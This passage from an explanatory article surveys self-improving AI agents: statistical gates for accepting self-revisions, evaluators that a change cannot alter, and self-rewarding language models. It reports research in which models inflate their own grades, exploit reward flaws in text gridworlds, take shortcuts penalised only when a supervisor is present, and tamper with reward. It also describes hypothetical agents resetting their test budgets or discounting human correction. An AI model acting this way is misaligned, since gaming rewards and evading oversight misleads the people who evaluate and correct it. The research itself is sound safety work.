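| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

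The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes between them because a candidate needs a large lead to pass the test. By a rough calculation, if a Hoeffding test divides a 5% error probability evenly over 30 rounds, a candidate has to lead by more than 25 percentage points on 200 examples.

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. Each accepted change therefore allows a more lenient test later. The gate also allows small losses. With the settings in the experiment, it guarantees that on average no more than 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 points or more. An agent could lose 9 points with every change and still meet this guarantee. In 2021, Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this kind of gradual decline, known as bio-creep, in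 medical software.

The measured results were much better than the guarantee. TRUST finished only about a point ahead of the greedy gate on average, but its progress was steadier. On average, the greedy agents' scores fell as much as 5 points below an earlier peak, compared with 0.05 points under TRUST.

A lifetime budget can also end progress. Suppose no test result is more than B times as likely under a real improvement as under a useless change. Then even an excellent change passes the k-th test with probability at most Bα_k, so the expected number of accepted changes over an infinite life is at most B times the budget. With B = 1,000 and a budget of 5%, the limit is 50 changes. Wu and colleagues note that an agent can escape this limit if its later tests collect more evidence.

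*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different limit. Its gate requires gains on tasks the agent previously failed to outweigh possible losses on tasks it previously passed. Suppose the gate allows scores on the passed tasks to change by 5 points on average and must count the whole change as a loss. For an agent that passes 96% of its tasks, the possible loss is 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points overall, but repairing every failure would gain only 4 points, so no revision can pass, even with unlimited data. A rule that measures each candidate revision's actual losses can go beyond this limit.

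### When a change alters the data

These guarantees normally assume that tasks come from the same distribution before and after a revision. But an agent that learns from its own deployment also affects the data used to judge it.

Suppose the delivery firm's program quotes customers a delivery time of θ hours. Drivers slow down when the quote is longer, so the average trip takes 1 + eθ hours. The program retrains by setting θ to the average time of the latest trips:

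| Retraining rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote if e = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Quote if e = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | Grows without limit |

Testing changes on past trips can't stop this. With e = 1.2 and a quote of 1 hour, trips take 2.2 hours, so the quote is 1.2 hours too low. A new quote of 2.2 hours fits those records exactly, and with enough data it passes any test on them. After the program adopts it, trips take 3.64 hours, and the error grows to 1.44 hours.

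Perdomo and colleagues gave a general condition for retraining to settle down in 2020, and Sengupta applies it to agents that revise themselves. Let ε be the most that the data distribution can shift for each unit of change in the agent's parameters. If the loss has a curvature of at least γ, and its slope changes by at most β per unit, then repeated retraining converges when

ε < γ/β.

For the squared error of a quote, γ and β are equal and ε is e, so the condition is e < 1. Perdomo and colleagues call the resting point performatively stable, meaning that the agent's parameters are the best ones for the data they produce. A stable point can still be bad by the outer criterion. With e = 0.5, the final quote is accurate, but customers wait two hours for trips that would take one hour if the quote were zero.

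Sengupta designed a gate that runs the old and new versions side by side and subtracts a penalty for any shift the change causes. The penalty depends on ε, which the designer must supply because no known method can estimate it with a guarantee while the agent runs. Sengupta conjectures that the guarantees still hold when the agent's changes influence its own data.

The complete design combines several gates with other mechanisms, such as tests that the model writes for itself and a search over small code edits. On 52 software-repair tasks, it raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with the language model GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with GPT-5.5. The controls used the same surrounding software with these mechanisms switched off.

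Each figure comes from a single run. Sengupta left the gate on harness edits out of these runs because it took about 90 minutes per round, compared with 7 for everything else. In a separate run with GPT-5.5 and only that gate switched on, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent was effectively the same as the control, but it solved 36 tasks instead of 29. If chance can change the result by seven tasks, gains of four and five are weak evidence.

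### Why a validation gain is not enough

Reusing the same data causes a similar problem even when the world doesn't react. If 1,000 candidates answer 100 yes-or-no questions at random, the best will typically get about 66 right by luck. An agent that keeps revising itself against one validation set can select a lucky candidate in the same way. TRUST therefore requires more evidence from examples it has used before. In the experiment above, it assumes that reuse makes a bad candidate look at most 2 points better. Gao and colleagues have no method for calculating the right allowance from data.

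In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider a learner that can change which predictors it is able to represent, and they identify the capacity of that set of predictors as what has to stay bounded. They measure capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the set can fit every possible labelling. A classifier that uses the sign of a polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points, so a polynomial of degree 19 fits 20 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit will therefore reach a perfect score, which is not evidence that it has learned anything.

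Their theorem concerns the set of all predictors the agent could reach through its own revisions. Some fixed number of examples is enough for near-optimal learning on every data distribution if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A version with just one fixed predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can switch among unlimited such versions may be able to fit anything.

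Wang and colleagues therefore propose two gates. A change has to keep the agent inside a set of predictors with a VC dimension of at most K, which the designer fixes before looking at the validation data. It also has to improve the validation score by τ + 2ε_V, where τ is the true gain that the designer wants to guarantee and ε_V bounds the validation error of every predictor in the set at once. Ignoring constants,

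ε_V = √((K + log(1/δ))/n).

With K = 10, 95% confidence and 1,300 validation examples, ε_V is about 0.1, so a change has to gain 20 points more than τ. With K = 100, it has to gain 56 points more than τ. This margin lets the agent reuse the same validation data for any number of changes, and each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 40%, the lowest possible error is 10%, and τ is 5 points, the agent can make at most six changes.

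The theorem covers the worst case for ordinary prediction, with independent examples from a fixed distribution. Large neural networks often learn well despite very high capacity. An agent that crosses the boundary may therefore still learn, but it is no longer guaranteed to do so for every distribution.

### What a change must not alter

All these gates need an evaluator that the proposed change can't alter. For a change to the inner reward, that evaluator is the outer criterion. Even a Gödel machine can replace its own proof checker only after the existing checker has accepted a proof. Wu and colleagues put the scoring rule, access to the test data, the test itself and the record of the budget in a protected layer. The record needs as much protection as the scoring rule, because if a change let the agent reset its test counter whenever it restarted, the agent would get a new 5% budget each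 time, and after twenty restarts the chance of a bad change could again be as high as 64%.

Letting the agent revise its gate creates a regress, because something then has to check those revisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that every change to the gate should preserve the same limit on capacity, but don't claim to have solved the problem. In a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), they describe an agent that gradually gives less weight to human correction while its task performance keeps improving. A gate that measures only task performance could pass all of those changes.

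## What happens when language models supply their own reward?

In self-rewarding training, a language model grades its own answers, and the grades determine which answers it learns from. Training changes the grader along with the rest of the model, so there is no protected evaluator like the one a gate relies on. The upper and lower levels are the same network. The method is attractive mainly because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

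### One round of self-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried the method on Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of grading, which they kept only if the grades matched people's rankings. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
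2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The program pairs the highest-graded answer with the lowest, and discards ties.
5. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser.

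The resulting model writes and grades the answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds, with GPT-4 judging the contests in the third column:

| Model | Agreement with people's rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

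The model became better at answering and slightly better at grading, but its gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. Its answers more than doubled in length, and evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher, so the win rates may overstate the improvement. Human raters also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but the raters were the researchers themselves.

The training still relied on outside judgment. Another company's model, Claude 2, helped choose when to stop training in each round. Grading examples based on people's rankings had already raised the judge's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, while two rounds of self-rewarding added only three percentage points.

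This design gives the model no direct reward for generous grading. If it raised every grade by a point, the same answers would win, and if it gave every answer a 5, the program would discard all the pairs. Training also adjusts the answers rather than the grades. The more likely failure is that the answers drift towards whatever the judge overrates, such as length.

Later methods try to improve the judge. In Meta-Rewarding, the model also grades its own judgements and trains on the better ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that when the judge stops improving, this limits the feedback and leads to reward hacking. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. For mathematics and programming, many developers now base rewards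 on what a program can check, such as whether code runs correctly.

### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed the protection that comes from comparing answers. Their model writes an answer, gives it a grade from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. They prove that controlling the reward channel beats doing the task under three conditions:

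- Some action always earns the maximum reward of 1.
- No action that only does the task earns more than r_task on average, where r_task is below 1.
- The first action is available in every state.

An agent that always takes the first action earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. If it does the task honestly for one step and then behaves optimally, it earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − r_task less. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, the totals are 10 and 9.8. The advantage disappears only if doing the task honestly can also earn the maximum reward, r_task = 1.

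To find out whether real models learn this, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. They compared three arms, with these results for summaries:

| Arm | Does the model grade itself? | Reward | Grade minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score | – |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score | about 0.55 |
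| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | about 0.92 |

In the Selfgrade arm, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the Control arm. Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where the right answer is clear.

The Honest and Selfgrade arms have the same grading step, so the extra inflation in the Selfgrade arm must come from the link between grade and reward. The 0.55 is harder to interpret because Africa and Ting measured the accuracy of summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words scores badly on that measure. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from comparing two different scales.

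Mistral inflated its own grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward. But in this arm, correct answers earned more reward only if the model graded them higher, so Mistral may have kept a skill it already had.

### Gaming a grader and seeking a new objective

Africa and Ting's experiment supports the claim that self-grading fails when a model can game the grader, but it doesn't test whether language models seek to change their objective. The reward always equaled the grade, and the models had no way to change that rule. Their training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes an output more likely if its reward was above the recent average. High grades that first appear by chance therefore become more common, whether or not the model has a goal or understands where its reward comes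 from.

A test of the second claim would offer a model a new reward rule that leads to results its current rule would score poorly. The hedonistic agent described earlier would accept the new rule if it gave more reward, and the realistic agent would refuse it. A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues comes closer to such a test. According to Metoyer's summary, language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. However, tampering to get a higher score is different from preferring another goal.

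Africa and Ting warn that a model that better understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its reward. Their experiments don't test this either.

### Agreement with itself as the reward

A model can also reward itself without writing any grades. The program can sample several answers to a question and reward the most common one, or it can reward each answer according to the probability the model assigns it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the second method, in which the reward for answer y to question x is log π(y | x). Each new model maximises this reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous model.

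If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best new model makes each answer's probability proportional to the square of its old probability. For a question with three possible answers, this gives:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 50% | 60% | 71% | 86% | 97% |
| Second answer | 40% | 38% | 29% | 14% | 3% |
| Third answer | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Training a model on its own reward can improve accuracy without any new information. Suppose the model's most likely answer is right on 70% of questions and its second most likely answer is right on the rest. Four rounds of training raise the accuracy of its sampled answers from 47% to 69%, but accuracy can never exceed 70%. If the most likely answer is right on only 30% of questions, the same training lowers accuracy from 43% to 31%. The reward rises in both cases.

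Fu and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which log-probability rewards did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question with complete certainty. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Co-rewarding, a method whose developers attribute collapse to a "self-consistent illusion". The method instead takes its rewards from agreement across different questions, or from a copy of the model that changes more slowly.

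Fu and colleagues' main theorem concerns the share of questions on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n samples each, this share is, with high probability, at most about

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here γ is a margin (not a discount factor), the smallest gap in log-probability between the model's most likely answer and its second most likely. The lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer, on any question in any round, is c. To get κ₀, take 1/(the probability of the most likely answer) for each question at the start, and average over questions. The theorem assumes that γ and c are both above zero and that the class of models contains the ideal next model.

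The theorem needs no assumption about the quality of the grader because its bound does not concern correctness. The paper defines the "optimal" answer as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that puts all its probability on a wrong answer satisfies the bound.

Fu and colleagues also argue that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, because the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially. But c covers the starting round as well, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. This means the second term in the brackets never exceeds the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model makes c small, so the bound stays large however many rounds follow.

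For long answers, c is tiny. A model that assigns 90% probability to each of 100 successive words gives the whole answer a probability of about 0.003%. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, each round would need more than 150,000 samples before the bound fell below 1, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Yuan and colleagues used between 4,000 and 7,000 pairs a round.

### How accurate must the grader be?

Zhu and colleagues approached the question by experiment. They measured how often a model's verdicts on its own current answers matched those of GPT-5, which also judged the quality of the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on a safety task, the initial agreement was 84.8%. They then flipped a share of the correct verdicts at random before training:

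| Correct verdicts flipped | Initial agreement | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | +2.3 points |
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 60% | 33.9% | −34.3 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −78.3 |

Improvement turns to decline at quite a high accuracy. The threshold depends on the model and the task, so 80% isn't a general safety standard.

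Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen judge to separate the effect of bad grades from the effect of a deteriorating grader. Both versions shared the same first update. With an initial agreement of 72.1%, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points over the next two rounds when the model kept grading itself, but by only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. With an initial agreement of 17.0%, it fell by a further 48.8 points when the model graded itself and 6.0 points with the frozen judge. The regret bounds for learned rewards take the error in the reward as given, but here training on the reward increases that error.

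Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that the model uses the same parameters to answer and to judge. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss that trains the answers, and g_j the gradient of the judge's own loss. A small training step of size η on the answer loss changes the judge's loss by about −η(g_a · g_j). A step that improves the answers therefore also improves the judge if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but if bad grades turn g_a against g_j, the step makes the judge worse. They prove both results for a single small step, but not that the damage builds up over many rounds.

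Their remedy removes from each update a part that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. They tested it against deliberate manipulation of the training prompts, which in the worst case lowered the answer quality of Llama-3.2-3B from 88.6% to 32.1%. With the remedy, quality ended at 66.6%. The same model also collapsed without manipulation, falling to 45.4%. With the remedy it reached 84.4%, still below where it started. For three stronger models, the remedy lowered final quality by only 0.2–0.3 points in ordinary training.

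The model's effective reward function changes in these experiments, since its verdicts change. But this is a side effect of shared parameters, and the training does not reward the model for causing it.

### Language models in the safety gridworlds

A reward from outside the model prevents it from inflating its own grades, but the model can still exploit the reward's flaws. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts Leike and colleagues' safety gridworlds into text. The environment sets the visible reward, and a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. The experiments therefore don't test self-grading or whether the model wants a different objective.

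Çağatan and Zhao trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the boat race, an agent should complete laps but also gets a reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over one tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned a visible reward of about 50, so the models failed to find the best policy even for the reward they were trained on. Metoyer's agents failed in much the same way.

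Another task has a shortcut that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Here the exploit is the best policy for the visible reward. The largest model scored about 40 on that reward and 25 on the hidden score. Before training, the models scored poorly on both, with no such gap.

Giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, and showing them more of their past moves all failed to change the outcome. A small bonus for random choices had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

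Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models without training them, and described some of the results as reward hacking. That claim is too strong, because the prompts didn't explain the rewards. In the boat race, all four models had higher hidden scores than visible rewards. High hidden scores can also be misleading. In a task about accepting interruptions, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

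*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) turns some of the gridworlds into office work. In its version of the boat race, an agent working in support can game the ticket-resolution figures.

### An outside supervisor

Some recent systems generate their own tasks as well as their own training signal. One part proposes a problem, another solves it, and a verifier checks the result, for example by running code. This check makes grades harder to inflate, but only for the properties it tests.

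*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a separate language model, the supervisor, to two systems of this kind, AZR and R-Zero. The supervisor reads the proposed tasks, the reasoning, the answers and the verifier's results. It points out errors and risks but doesn't give solutions or set the reward. The program adds a summary of its comments to the instructions for the next step.

One of their tests measured how often each model resisted an opportunity for reward hacking:

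| System | Before self-training | After self-training | With fixed safety instructions | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| AZR-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| AZR-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| AZR-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| R-Zero-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| R-Zero-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

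Self-training reduced resistance in five of the six systems. The supervisor recovered some or all of the loss and did better than fixed instructions every time, but three systems remained below their starting level. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/41, which suggests that the test has only 41 cases. If so, the 4.8-point gain for AZR-Coder-14B is two cases, and the 39-point gain for R-Zero-8B is sixteen.

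The supervisor also lowered the success rate of harmful requests in all six systems. In R-Zero-8B, for example, the rate fell from 12.8% to 7.9%. In AZR-Coder-3B it fell only from 24.1% to 22.5%, still above the 15.6% measured before self-training. Coding and mathematics scores changed by less than two points.

Comments based on the verifier's results were the most useful. Removing them lowered performance across five measures by an average of 14.3%, compared with 6.2% for removing comments on the model's reasoning. Reviewing 30–40% of the material gave nearly the full benefit.

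These scores measure how the systems behaved at particular points in training. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether a repair lasts once an agent starts adapting again.
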